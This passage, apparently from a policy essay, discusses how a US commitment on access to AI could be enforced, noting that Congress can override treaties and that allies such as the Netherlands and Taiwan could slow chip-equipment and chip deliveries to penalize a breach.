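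Even a signed commitment may not hold, because under American law Congress can override a treaty's domestic effect by passing a later statute. Outsiders would need someone who could penalize a breach. America's allies are the most likely candidates, since the United States depends on them far more for AI than it did for satellites, as Forethought notes. The Netherlands makes the chipmaking machines and Taiwan makes the chips. If an arbitrator found that Washington had cut off a country without good reason, the agreement could allow these suppliers to slow deliveries to American buyers until access resumed. They would be reluctant to do so while they relied on American protection, but they would have their own reasons to want the power, since the June order cut off allies as well.
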